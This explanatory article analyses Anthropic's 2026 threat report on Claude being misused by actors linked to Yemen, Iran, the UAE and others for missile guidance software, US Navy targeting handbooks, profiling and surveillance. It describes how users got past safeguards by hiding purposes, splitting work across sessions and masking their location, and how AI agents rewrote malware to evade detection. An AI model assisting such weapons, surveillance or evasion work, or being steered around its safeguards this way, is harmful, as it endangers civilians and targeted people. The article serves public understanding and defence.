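# Claude and national security risks in the Middle East

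## What did Al-Monitor report, and what lies behind it?

Claude is an artificial intelligence system made by the US company Anthropic. It holds conversations, writes text and code, and can carry out longer tasks by operating other software. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people in or linked to Yemen, Iran, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and other countries had used Claude for missile software, military intelligence, surveillance and covert propaganda.

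Days later, *Middle East confronts AI risks* (2026), a 15 September newsletter from the regional news outlet Al-Monitor, drew on the disclosure. Only the newsletter's title and a one-sentence summary are available to non-subscribers. The summary says that governments in the Middle East are pouring billions into AI while Claude "comes under scrutiny for creating national security risks". It does not say who is scrutinizing Claude, but Al-Monitor placed two related articles next to the newsletter, and both concern Anthropic's disclosure.

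Jack Dutton's article for Al-Monitor, *Claude AI used for missile, influence projects in UAE, Iran, Yemen* (2026), appeared on 11 September and was based on a report that Anthropic had released the day before. In *Anthropic report*, an article for the US outlet Axios, Basu (2026) described a debate in Washington that week over warnings that AI could one day destroy humanity, and called Anthropic's cases "a more immediate wake-up call".

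The Middle East cases all concern the misuse of Claude. In each, people set the aims and Claude did part of the work. None involves Claude pursuing its own goals or an intruder breaking into Anthropic's systems.

### The threat report

Security companies have long published threat reports that describe the attackers they have caught and how those attackers worked. Dutton's source, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is one of these and follows three from 2025. Anthropic released it on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. It is 154 pages long, the news agency AFP reported in Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026).

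The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm:

- cyber operations
- influence operations, meaning deceptive efforts to shape opinion
- surveillance
- scams and fraud
- biological misuse
- conventional weapons development
- distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers (Anthropic objects to rivals doing this covertly and on a large scale)

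The Middle East cases are in three of these: influence, surveillance and weapons. Of the six cases in the weapons chapter, three are from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen. An Iranian case about tracking US warships is in the surveillance chapter rather than the weapons chapter. The region is also a target in the cyber chapter, where Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that probed government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, and a Russian espionage group whose targets were mostly in Ukraine and Europe but included some in the Middle East.

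The users worked with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, Anthropic's small, medium and large models. The more capable classes, Fable and Mythos, appear in the report only in a distillation case. Zhipu, a Chinese AI lab, tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, gave up when Fable's protections spoiled the results, and switched to an Opus model and another US company's model. The Middle East cases are therefore a poor guide to what the same people could have done with Fable, which is more capable but also more heavily guarded in some fields.

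The cases also don't show how common such misuse is. Anthropic wrote that they "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. The mix of countries may reflect where Anthropic's investigators looked as much as where misuse occurred.

### Terms and rules

"Threat actor" is Anthropic's term for a person or group that uses its systems to do harm. Anthropic gives each one a number with the prefix GTG, for Generative Threat Group. The group in Yemen, for example, is GTG-87001. The number is an internal label for a pattern of activity, so Anthropic can assign one without knowing anybody's name or employer.

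Anthropic uses two measures repeatedly in the cases. One is uplift, the difference AI made to an actor, which the company tries to judge by speed, scale and depth. For influence operations, it also uses the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far material has spread. Category One means the material stayed within a single community on a single platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure.

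Several groups used Claude Code, a version of Claude for programming. Unlike a chatbot, which gives the user code to try out, Claude Code can write a program in the user's own files, run it, read the error messages and correct it, with little supervision. It matters so much in the weapons and surveillance cases because it can do work like a junior engineer's rather than only supply information.

Anthropic's terms of service bind users to rules on what they may do with Claude and where they may use it. The rules on conduct are in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. Users may not develop weapons or the software that operates them, including targeting and fire control. They may not track people without consent or build tools to do so, and they may not run fake accounts, fake news outlets or front organisations to mislead the public. The policy allows contracts with "certain governmental customers" to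 adjust the restrictions. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to such documents, the current wording took effect on 12 November 2026 and added provisions on weapons, so it is later than every case in the threat report. The older version already forbade weapons design, non-consensual surveillance and coordinated fake accounts, and Anthropic cited those bans in the Middle East cases.

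The Supported Regions Policy sets out where people can use Claude. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, which is undated, lists the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Israel, Turkey, Iraq and most of their neighbours, but not Iran, Yemen, Syria or Sudan. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* also excludes any firm that is more than half owned by companies from an excluded country, wherever the firm operates. Someone in the UAE could open an account normally, while users in Iran had to hide their location. Anthropic found some of them doing so with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks (VPNs), which make internet traffic appear to come from another country.

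Anthropic finds offenders in several ways. Claude may refuse a request. Automatic filters called classifiers scan traffic and flag or block certain kinds of content. A Threat Intelligence team then investigates suspicious accounts, links them through shared infrastructure or habits, and compares what users typed with public sources. Some users made this easy by naming their own institutions in conversation. Anthropic also acts on outside tips, such as one from OpenAI, a rival AI company, that led it to a propaganda operation in Kenya. In a separate analysis, Anthropic counted 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse alone between March 2025 and March 2026, and credited both the automated systems and the investigators with finding them.

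Anthropic may see the plans and drafts for a propaganda campaign, whereas a social media platform tends to notice the campaign once the posts are circulating. However, Anthropic cannot see what happens to the material after it leaves Claude, and has to piece that together from public research and other companies.

After an investigation, Anthropic bans the accounts, adjusts its filters and, in many cases, passes information to governments and other companies. In the weapons chapter, Anthropic defined "disrupted" more narrowly than usual, as having banned every account it could link to the actor. A ban doesn't remove software that Claude has already helped write. In Mali, a consultant had built a national phone-surveillance system with Claude's help, and it stayed in place after the ban. Banned users can also return under new identities. The operator of a platform serving virus researchers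 was back within days.

### The groups and wars behind the cases

The Houthis, formally called Ansar Allah, are an armed movement from Yemen's far north, backed by Iran. They seized the capital, Sanaa, in 2014, and a Saudi-led coalition went to war against them the next year. They control the northwest of Yemen and were on the offensive when Anthropic published, as Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) noted.

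The leaders of Iran's 1979 revolution created the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), or Revolutionary Guards, as a military force alongside the regular army. It answers to the Supreme Leader, runs much of the country's missile programme and commands the Basij, a militia that helps suppress dissent. The threat report mentions the IRGC mainly in connection with propaganda. Iranian users wrote messages in the voice of an IRGC spokesperson, and channels aligned with the force spread some of the users' content. Anthropic did not name the IRGC as the operator of any account.

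The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) is an exiled opposition group. It fought the Shah before the revolution and broke with the new Islamic Republic soon afterward. Its political front is the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), whose president is Maryam Rajavi. The group opposes both the present government and the monarchists who support the Shah's family, and its propaganda targets both.

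The Muslim Brotherhood is a Sunni Islamist movement that began in Egypt in 1928 and has branches and offshoots across the Arab world. The UAE has classed it as a terrorist organisation since 2014. The UAE also has interests in Sudan, where the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023. UN experts and others have accused the UAE of arming the paramilitaries, which it denies. This is why UN human rights investigators are among the targets in the Emirati case.

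Some of the Iranian propaganda was about the 2026 war that set the United States and Israel against Iran. Anthropic found users attributing false claims to Western research institutes in a campaign about the war.

### Who did what

The missile work Anthropic reported came only from Yemen. Its one Emirati case is an influence operation against the Muslim Brotherhood and against UN critics of the UAE's conduct in Sudan. Dutton's headline puts "missile, influence projects" before "UAE, Iran, Yemen", which could be misread to mean that the UAE used Claude to work on missiles. Dutton's opening phrase, "military and government actors", is also more definite than Anthropic's wording, since the company did not identify the Yemeni group as part of any army or government.

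The Houthis' role is a second source of confusion. Anthropic wrote "northern Yemen" and named no organisation, as Dutton pointed out in Al-Monitor. Other outlets were less careful. The technology site Tom's Hardware ran the headline *Iran and Houthi rebels used Anthropic's Claude AI to target US warships*, and the Emirati newspaper The National ran *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* (Harisi, 2026). Naming the Houthis is a sensible guess, because they hold the northwest and it is hard to imagine anyone test-firing rockets there without at least their tolerance. But it is still a guess about who employed these people, and Anthropic may have had reasons for not making it in public.

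Anthropic's wording varies a good deal from case to case. It uses "Iran-nexus" for a connection to Iran, without saying that the state gave the orders. In other cases it named an institution or stated how confident it was. The table gives its language for eleven cases. In the first nine, the users were in the region or had links to it. The last two, a Turkish company that worked on Malaysian politics and a Chinese operation with targets in Syria, are borderline.

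The Yemeni and naval cases are national security matters in the usual sense, but not all of the others are. In several, the people most at risk were Iranian citizens, whom their own authorities or an exile group wanted to watch.

| Case | Who used Claude | Purpose | Anthropic's wording on responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-87001 | A weapons engineering group in Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | "a cell of threat actors based in northern Yemen" |
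| GTG-30005 | The holder of one account with links to Iran | Targeting handbooks on US naval forces; software for domestic surveillance | "an Iran-nexus threat actor" |
| GTG-30004 | An actor with links to Iran | Profiles of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora; disguising malware | "an Iran-nexus threat actor" |
| GTG-34007 | Two linked Iranian units with 16 accounts | Tools for identifying and profiling Iranians | High confidence: "associated with Iranian paramilitary domestic security entities" |
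| GTG-30006 | An actor using free accounts | Malware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran | "an Iranian threat actor" |
| GTG-54009 | A commercial surveillance vendor | Profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf | "by, or on behalf of," S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean firm |
| GTG-34001 | Three accounts in Iranian propaganda bodies | Planning and writing state propaganda under false sources | Actors "working within or on behalf of a named Iranian state propaganda institution" |
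| GTG-84006 | People linked to the MEK, at least four of them staff of NCRI media | Impersonating an activist; profiling Iranians; propaganda | Central tasking "likely", degree of control unverified |
| GTG-84002 | A single operator | Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood and UN critics of the UAE | Linked "with high confidence to UAE government officials" |
| GTG-84005 | A technology company in Istanbul | Fake accounts and fake news for Malaysian politics | "clear links to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri" |
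| GTG-14010 | A Chinese-speaking operator | Tracking and recruiting Uyghurs in Syria | Low confidence: "a contractor working on behalf of PRC state security" |

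## What did a group in northern Yemen use Claude for?

The people behind GTG-87001 used Claude to write software that steers rockets and missiles. They test-fired one guided rocket, apparently without success. They should not have had accounts, because Yemen is not a supported country.

The threat report describes four cases of people using Claude to develop weapons, and the Yemen case is the only one in which Anthropic described a live firing. A Russian group working on a drone swarm tested its software in simulation and loaded code onto circuit boards. The other two cases, both Chinese, involved specifications, proposals and software for torpedo defence and electronic warfare.

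### Three weapons programmes

Anthropic found the group running three programmes:

- a guided rocket, with a mass-produced flight computer of the class found in phones and a homing system for the last phase of flight
- a multi-stage ballistic missile, with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km
- a set of missile variants under the name "R2000", one of them with a hypersonic glide vehicle

These differ greatly in difficulty. An unguided rocket goes roughly where its crew pointed it, while a guided one corrects its course on the way. A homing rocket senses its target near the end of its flight and steers towards it.

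A ballistic missile fires its engines early in flight and then coasts along an arc, like a thrown ball. To extend its range, engineers stack several stages, each of which drops away when its fuel runs out. Each extra stage adds an engine that must light on time and a separation that can go wrong.

A hypersonic glide vehicle launches on a rocket, separates from it and glides towards the target at more than five times the speed of sound. Long-range ballistic missiles also reach such speeds, but a glider can keep changing course, which makes it harder to intercept. The glider must also withstand intense heat while steering. Harisi noted in The National that the technology normally belongs to some of the world's most advanced military powers.

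The only field test Anthropic described was of the guided rocket. The 2,000 km range was a goal the group stated, and the glide vehicle was one of a set of proposed variants. Neither is evidence that the group could build such a missile.

### What guidance software does

Engineers divide the job into guidance, navigation and control. Navigation software works out where the vehicle is, how fast it is moving and which way it points. Guidance software picks a path from there to the target. Control software moves the fins or the engine to keep the vehicle on that path and stop it tumbling. The flight computer repeats the cycle many times a second.

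The Houthis' anti-ship missiles use the usual combination of two guidance systems. The War Zone's *Yemen Bound Missile Parts, Sensor Systems Seized In SEAL Raid* describes a family of Iranian cruise missiles, based on a Chinese design, that have turned up in Houthi hands. An inertial navigation system, which tracks the missile's own movements, brings it to the general area of the target. An active radar seeker sends out radar signals and detects the echo from a ship.

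The principles are in textbooks, and hobbyists can download free autopilots for small aircraft. The hard part is making everything work together on a particular vehicle. Small sensor errors add up over a flight. A rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel and handles differently at different speeds, so a correction that works at one moment may be too weak or too strong a few seconds later.

Engineers therefore spend much of their time on simulations, in which a computer calculates how the vehicle would fly. A simulation is only as accurate as its description of the real rocket, so they eventually have to launch one. A launch usually destroys the vehicle, so if they find a mistake only then, they have to build another rocket to test the fix. Teams normally need people who know aerodynamics, sensors and low-level programming, and who can tell a software fault from a mechanical one.

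### Claude as an engineering team

The group used Claude Code, in Anthropic's words, "in place of human software engineers". They had Claude adapt an open-source autopilot to the phone-class computer, write software to control the rocket and estimate its position, adjust the settings, prepare the code for the hardware and run a flight simulation.

The users also ran several copies of Claude at once. One wrote code, another did research, and a third reviewed the code. Anthropic compared this to a lead engineer delegating work to a small team.

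Programmers outside the weapons field divide work among AI agents in a similar way. Each agent can concentrate on one task, the agents can work in parallel, and a reviewer that didn't write the code may notice errors the writer missed. However, copies of the same model are likely to miss some of the same errors. A reviewer working from text also can't check whether the real rocket weighs what the simulation assumes. People still had to set the goals, supply the measurements and build the rocket.

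Anthropic placed the group's activity on a diagram that engineers call the "V". The left side runs down from the overall requirements to the detailed design, and the right side runs up through integration and testing. The guidance work stretched from breaking down the requirements to testing, a much larger role for Claude than answering an occasional technical question, although Anthropic said it had only limited visibility into the wider programme.

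Claude seems to have taken the place of programmers on a team that already knew something about rockets. News reports made the substitution sound more complete than it was. According to the AFP story in Naharnet, the software would otherwise have required a team of engineers, which is a fair description of the programming. But Anthropic also wrote, of its weapons-development cases in general, that the users already had access to the hardware and expertise in it.

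The group hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so that no single conversation revealed the whole project. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all.

### The failed test and the bans

At some point the group fired its guided rocket. Anthropic infers that the test failed because the users returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Their return is good evidence that something disappointed them, but weak evidence about the quality of Claude's code, because a rocket can fail for many reasons unrelated to software, such as a bad motor or a loose connection.

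Failed tests are also a normal part of developing a rocket. Engineers learn from them if they can find the cause, and the group's quick return to Claude suggests that it was using Claude to speed up that step too. Anthropic had no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

Anthropic found the activity through its own investigations into suspected weapons development. It banned the accounts and passed information to governments and companies. By then, the group had built a simulation toolkit that works offline. The toolkit doesn't depend on Claude or on engineering software such as MATLAB, a commercial program that many engineers use to design control systems.

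With the toolkit, the group can keep testing design changes without launching anything, and no foreign company can switch it off. But a simulator only calculates what a given design would do, so it can't replace Claude for writing new flight software or suggesting why a real rocket went off course. The ban probably slowed the group down, but the group kept part of what it had gained. How much it lost also depends on whether its members could turn to another company's model.

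### What the Houthis could already do

Governments, UN panels and private investigators usually learn about weapons programmes by collecting wreckage and smuggled parts and tracing them to their makers. Anthropic could see what the users were trying to do, but had no rocket to examine. The physical evidence others have collected is about the Houthis, whom Anthropic did not name, but it is the best guide to what is available to weapons makers in northern Yemen.

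The Houthis have already fired missiles about as far as the group hoped to reach. In May 2025 they hit Ben Gurion Airport near Tel Aviv with a ballistic missile, according to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025). The airport is roughly 2,000 km from the Houthis' territory. XCEPT, a research programme on conflict, gives a reach of up to 2,600 km, but that figure covers drones as well as missiles, so it doesn't show that any Houthi missile can fly that far.

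The UN panel, which monitors sanctions, also counted at least 25 verified attacks on merchant ships from September 2024 onwards. Two of them, in July 2025, sank the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*. That month, the Houthis' leader, Abdulmalik al-Houthi, claimed more than 1,679 attacks with missiles, drones and boats since November 2023.

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic published, the Houthis used ballistic missiles and drones to strike Saudi oil facilities in Abha, Jizan and Najran and a military base in Khamis Mushait (Institute for the Study of War, *Iran Update, September 8, 2026*, 2026). None of the evidence connects those weapons with Claude.

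The Maritime Executive's *UN Report Details Houthis Attack Capabilities* summarises the panel's view that American and Israeli air strikes had depleted the Houthis' stocks of missiles and drones and killed a number of technical experts. The panel found that the Houthis could still launch missiles and drones.

#### Where the missiles come from

Much of the Houthis' arsenal depends on Iran. In January 2024 US forces stopped a dhow, a traditional sailing vessel, on its way from Iran to Yemen. Its cargo included propulsion, guidance and warheads for medium-range ballistic missiles and anti-ship cruise missiles, according to a US military statement quoted by Crisis Group. The Houthis had therefore been getting guidance, the part that the group was trying to write for itself, from abroad.

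Later seizures were larger. In June 2025 Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis captured 750 tonnes of weapons and equipment. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, examined more than 800 missile and drone components from seizures in 2024 and 2025. Its *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* reports a continuing supply of material of Iranian origin.

The June shipment contained parts from at least a dozen weapon systems, ten of them missile types, according to the organisation's work as quoted in The Jerusalem Post. Some of the electronics were less than two years old. The National's *Houthis expanding weapons cache with drones and missiles from Iran* (2026) contrasted this range of missiles with the ageing Soviet-era ones the Houthis had in 2014.

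Iranian officials deny sending the weapons. *Iranian Backing for the Houthis during the Gaza Strip War*, by the Israeli research centre ITIC, reports that they dismissed the accusation as American propaganda. ITIC's evidence includes Persian manuals from a captured ship and recorded confessions by the ship's seven crew members. The confessions deserve some caution because the men were prisoners when they made them, so the physical parts are stronger evidence.

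The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* describes a Houthi movement that increasingly assembles and makes weapons in Yemen, with parts from a network that stretches across the Indian Ocean. Basha Report, a publication that tracks the Houthi arsenal, counts about 116 named systems that the Houthis have shown in public, including 25 surface-to-surface missiles. It attributes some to local production with Iranian support, some to assembly from smuggled parts and others to direct transfer from Iran. The count is little guide to quality, since a missile shown in a parade may never have flown.

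The UN panel's 2025 report is a better source for what the Houthis fired and what smugglers carried than for how much of a given missile Yemeni engineers designed. The panel had no arms expert while it was preparing the report, so it left out a detailed analysis of weapons, and the Houthis gave it no access to their territory.

#### What the software would have added

If the group was working for the Houthis, its work more likely made them more independent than extended their reach, since they could already strike targets 2,000 km away. A movement that can write its own guidance software needs fewer finished guidance kits from Iran, and it can keep developing missiles if a shipment is lost or an expert is killed. The guided rocket fits this explanation best, because it combined a cheap, widely available computer with free software. This is an inference from the design, as Anthropic did not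 publish the group's reasons.

Sanctions are poorly suited to stopping that kind of work. They depend largely on inspectors finding cargo, and a phone-class computer has many civilian uses. The UN Security Council was already concerned about such parts and asked the panel to report by April 2026 on dual-use components, which have both civilian and military uses, according to the United Nations. Software is even harder to intercept because it doesn't have to be shipped.

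The glide vehicle would have been a real advance, but it is the part of the project with the least evidence of development. The group could have named the variant without knowing how to build it.

### The Houthi reply and other reactions

Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthi political bureau, told the Associated Press it was "unreasonable and illogical" that the movement would rely on open sources to develop weapons. He said Houthi forces had built up their own modern production capabilities during the war with Saudi Arabia, and that all their weapons were for self-defence (El Deeb, 2026, *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*).

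Al-Assad has a point that the Houthis didn't need a chatbot to fight, since they already had working missiles, many with foreign guidance systems. But in the quoted remarks he argued that the story is implausible without addressing the accounts or the test firing. He also had an obvious reason to play down any dependence on an American product. And if the Houthis produce as much themselves as he claimed, they probably employ engineers who would find a coding assistant useful.

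Large US news outlets also pointed to the Houthis, with varying confidence. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* presented this as clear from context, while CNN wrote that the report "appears to point to" them. The Century Foundation describes a Houthi procurement system that hands work to contractors and subcontractors, so a team outside the formal ranks could still have been working for the movement.

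The defence press was more interested in the precedent. Trevithick (2026), in *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles*, presented the Yemeni and Iranian cases as a sign of what is to come and stressed that the users had got this far despite a commercial service's safeguards. Independent technical comment on the rocket is scarce. A missile engineer would want to see the flight software, test data or wreckage before judging how close the group came, and Anthropic has published none of these.

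## Who used Claude to gather intelligence on military and government targets?

Two actors linked to Iran used Claude to gather military and political intelligence. GTG-30005 compiled handbooks for targeting US naval forces, and GTG-30004 profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Two hacking groups from outside the region also had targets there. A Chinese-speaking group scanned government networks in the Middle East, and a group linked to Russia stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African authority.

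The Iran-linked actors relied largely on open-source intelligence, which is information gathered from public material such as photographs, ship signals and social media. Journalists, insurers and human rights investigators use the same methods. Under Anthropic's rules, whether such work is allowed depends on its purpose rather than the method.

### Handbooks on US naval forces

Anthropic traced the naval work to a single account. With Claude's help, the user wrote a program that collected public data in order to identify and track the positions of US naval forces in the region. The results went into what Anthropic called "targeting handbooks". The material included:

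- a roster of US personnel, with names from the captions of public military photographs
- the identifying codes that ships and aircraft broadcast
- scripts for searching commercial satellite images
- a list of public websites that reveal US naval movements

The user also had Claude list known security flaws in the kinds of equipment ships carry, including satellite terminals, communications gear and industrial controls. Manufacturers usually issue fixes for published flaws, but a ship at sea may get them late. Anthropic did not say that any US warship was vulnerable.

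Anthropic said the aim was to develop "targeting recommendations", but it published none of them. The phrase could mean advice on where to aim a missile, whose communications to hack, or both. Anthropic also named no ships, bases or operating areas, as Schuler (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*, an article for the shipping news site gCaptain.

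### Why public facts can be militarily useful

Each item on the list reveals little by itself. Ships and aircraft carry transponders, which broadcast their identity and position, mainly to prevent collisions. Warships can switch theirs off, but the supply ships and aircraft that support them may still be visible. Somebody who knows an aircraft's transponder code can pick it out of ordinary traffic and see where it keeps going. A satellite image of that area may then show a ship, and photo captions may show who serves on board. An attacker could use those names to write a convincing fake email.

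Together, such facts can show positions, which are soon out of date, and habits that may last for months, such as where a group of ships usually refuels.

Private companies already gather intelligence on US forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer (April 2026) described the website of MizarVision, a Chinese firm that had shared information on two US aircraft carrier groups and counts of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The firm claimed to have "exposed" the carrier groups' refuelling patterns before the war with Iran. The firm was advertising itself, but this suggests that an Iranian user didn't need Claude to learn roughly where the US Navy was.

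Claude mostly saved the labour an analyst would normally spend finding sources, writing a program to read each one, and working out which records refer to the same ship. Schuler wrote that Claude helped automate the collection, analysis and packaging of information that was already largely available. Experts quoted in CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* also thought AI had made this kind of work easier. Anthropic reported that in its own simulations, models were steadily getting better at intelligence tasks, such as finding people from fragments of information.

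A program can also repeat the search whenever new data appears. This one may have kept working after the ban if it ran on the user's own computer and didn't use Claude for each update. Anthropic did not say whether it did.

#### What a handbook can't do

Hitting a moving ship requires more recent information than a handbook can provide. A warship travelling at 30 knots covers about 55 km in an hour, so three hours after a satellite image is taken, the ship could be anywhere within about 165 km of the position shown. The radar on an anti-ship missile searches a much smaller area.

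The handbooks would have been more useful against ships in harbour, predictable supply routes and individual sailors than against large bases, whose locations are already widely known.

US forces used AI to choose targets in Iran. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, for Newsweek, that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven is an intelligence and command system, so its output goes to people who can order a strike. Anthropic described nothing comparable on the Iranian side, only one user who was compiling reference material. It did not say who, if anyone, received the material.

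The American experience also shows how targeting information can go wrong. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab killed 156 civilians. Media reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, although the Pentagon has not released its findings. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the AI's answer. Handbooks built from photo captions and tracking websites could easily contain old or mistaken entries, and Anthropic's account gives no indication that anyone verified them.

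### No known attack

Anthropic did not report that anyone used the handbooks in an attack. The Indian news agency IANS said in *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026) that it was unclear whether the intelligence had served any specific Iranian operation. IANS attributed this to the threat report, but Anthropic's description of the naval case does not address the question.

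Iranian forces attacked the US Navy in this period. IANS mentioned recent attacks on guided-missile destroyers and on the naval base in Bahrain, the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet. The United States said the ships had escaped and nobody was hurt, but the base was damaged. Iran was still striking US forces in the region in late November, according to O'Connor.

The public evidence doesn't connect these attacks with the handbooks. Anthropic dated the naval work only to the period its whole report covers, December 2025 to August 2026, so the user could have started before the war or during it. Iran's armed forces also have their own ways of finding ships, including coastal radar and drones. Showing that the handbooks played a part would take more specific evidence, such as an attack that followed one of the recommendations or a copy of a handbook found with a military unit.

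### Profiles of people in Israel and the diaspora

GTG-30004 already had a list of people to target and built an automated tool, with Claude coordinating the work, that searched public sources and added what it found to each person's profile. According to Anthropic, the tool covered hundreds of individuals in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, including Israelis inside and outside government. The actor also targeted diaspora organisations and wanted material on Americans.

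Since the list came first, Claude probably didn't choose most of the targets, but it made researching them faster. If an analyst needs two hours to research one person, 300 people would take about 15 weeks of full-time work. An automated tool can do much of this work in the background, which makes it practical to profile people who would not have been worth an analyst's time.

That matters most for people outside government, because an employee of a community organisation may have no guards or security training, while a senior official probably has both. A profile could help someone write a believable fake message, recruit an informant, or find where a person lives. Anthropic did not say which of these the actor intended, or that anyone on the list was harmed.

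In separate work, over several conversations in Persian, the actor modified a freely available program that steals login details from Windows computers. The actor also built a tool that changed the appearance of program code. Anthropic thought the tool was probably meant to disguise malware and make it harder to analyse. Antivirus software often identifies malicious programs by features of known malware, so changing how a program looks can help it avoid detection.

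Anthropic described the two projects as parallel and reported no use of the malware against the people on the list. The projects could be used together, since a profile helps an intruder trick someone into opening a file, and the password stealer is useful once the intruder is inside the computer. Unlike Anthropic's account, The Jerusalem Post's *Tehran used Claude to target US Navy, Israeli individuals* described the disguising of malware as growing out of the profiling system.

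### Chinese and Russian operations in the region

The people behind GTG-10007 were Chinese speakers, probably living in Changsha, in Hunan province. Anthropic identified two of them as computing undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for a hacking job at another.

They targeted about fifty organisations around the world and scanned government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. In a scan, software looks for systems reachable from the internet and checks them for known weaknesses. One AI agent divided the work among many others, and the group saved the results so that each round could start where the last one ended.

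Besides scanning, the group used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One project found more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment in a month. Thirteen other agents collected public material on a schedule, including US military and government web pages, and another program summarised it in the style of an intelligence report. This resembles the naval case, except that the collection ran unattended and covered a much wider range of subjects.

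Anthropic did not name any Middle Eastern government that the group had scanned, and it did not report a break-in at one. It wrote that the operators limited their hands-on intrusions to victims in China. This seems to conflict with another passage, which says the group retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. The automated tools may have retrieved those records, but Anthropic did not explain. The scans of Middle Eastern networks are still evidence of interest and preparation, and a record of weak points could be useful later or to someone else.

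Anthropic reported that the Russia-linked group, GTG-20006, broke into a government technology authority in an unnamed North African country. It said the group took over the server that managed the authority's accounts and copied more than 300,000 national identity records, along with registry data on more than half a million companies.

The theft was unusual for this group, which mainly pursued Ukrainian officials, European governments and makers of military drones. The records would still be valuable to a spy service because people can't easily change their name, date of birth or identity number. An intelligence officer who also had a register of companies could look for the people behind a business or invent a more convincing cover identity.

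Claude's role in the Russian operation was also more active than in the naval case. AI agents watched for signs that security products had recognised the group's malware, then rewrote the malware until the products no longer recognised it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* called this operation the most extensive of the hacking cases.

Anthropic linked the group to Russia based on its methods, its targets and a Russian-speaking operator. It said this was consistent with public reporting that connects the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the US and British governments have identified as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Other investigators can therefore compare Anthropic's findings with public reporting, which they can't do in the two Iranian cases.

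### "Iran-nexus" or Tehran?

Anthropic called both GTG-30004 and GTG-30005 "Iran-nexus", a label that covers anyone from a government employee to a contractor or a sympathiser. Many headlines dropped the qualification. The Jerusalem Post's headline named "Tehran", the usual shorthand for the Iranian government. Ceder's Navy Times article, *Iran used Claude to target US Navy in Middle East, Anthropic says* (2026), referred more loosely in its text to "Iranian bad actors". Ynet's headline, *Iran used American AI to track US Navy ships* (2026), also blamed Iran, but the story referred to an "Iran-linked group". Schuler and Basu used "Iran-linked" throughout their accounts of the naval case.

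The Israeli site Walla ran the most misleading headline. Its Hebrew news flash, *איראן השתמשה במודל AI של ארה"ב* (2026), said Iran had used an American AI model "to locate and attack" US Navy ships, but Anthropic reported no such attack.

The Iranian state may have been behind the naval case. The same account also developed software for Iranian state systems, including one for domestic surveillance, so the user probably had some working relationship with the authorities. Targeting advice on the US Navy during a war with Iran also has few other obvious customers. But a contractor could have done the work for another client, or privately in the hope of selling it. In a separate surveillance case, Anthropic reported evidence that senior Iranian officials had assigned tasks, but it reported no such evidence for the handbooks.

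The public evidence on GTG-30004 is even thinner. It consists of the choice of targets and the conversations in Persian, which many people outside Iran also speak. The quality of the work doesn't establish who was behind either operation, because AI now lets small groups do what once took a state. Anthropic warned investigators that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is responsible.

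### Official comment

Officials said little about these cases in public. Schuler, Basu, Ynet and IANS quoted no response to them from the US Navy, US Central Command (which runs American operations in the Middle East), or the Israeli or Iranian governments. Anthropic said it had shared intelligence on the naval case with government authorities but did not name them. Official confirmation would have helped because a navy could judge whether the handbooks contained anything accurate or new.

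Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, Gholamhossein Darzi, spoke about military AI in November in connection with American and Israeli attacks on Iran. At a Security Council meeting, he said that rapid technological advances "increase the risks of escalation, miscalculation and civilian casualties" and called for technology to be used only for peaceful purposes, O'Connor reported.

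## Who used Claude to watch civilians in and from the region?

Two Iranian security units, an Iranian malware developer, a commercial surveillance vendor and a Chinese-speaking operator used Claude to watch people in the Middle East or its diasporas. The account holder who compiled the handbooks on the US Navy also designed surveillance software for the Iranian state. Claude did work that would otherwise have needed programmers, analysts or translators.

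The Iranian units had tools in use and the Chinese-speaking operator was already talking to people in Syria, while the vendor's platform was still a pilot.

### Two Iranian units and one set of files

The 16 accounts that Anthropic grouped as GTG-34007 belonged to two units. One is an organisation with seven departments, and with offices across Iran's provinces. The other is a provincial unit in Qom, Iran's main centre of Shia learning. The two units shared no staff or code, but both entered what they collected into the same system, called "Arman".

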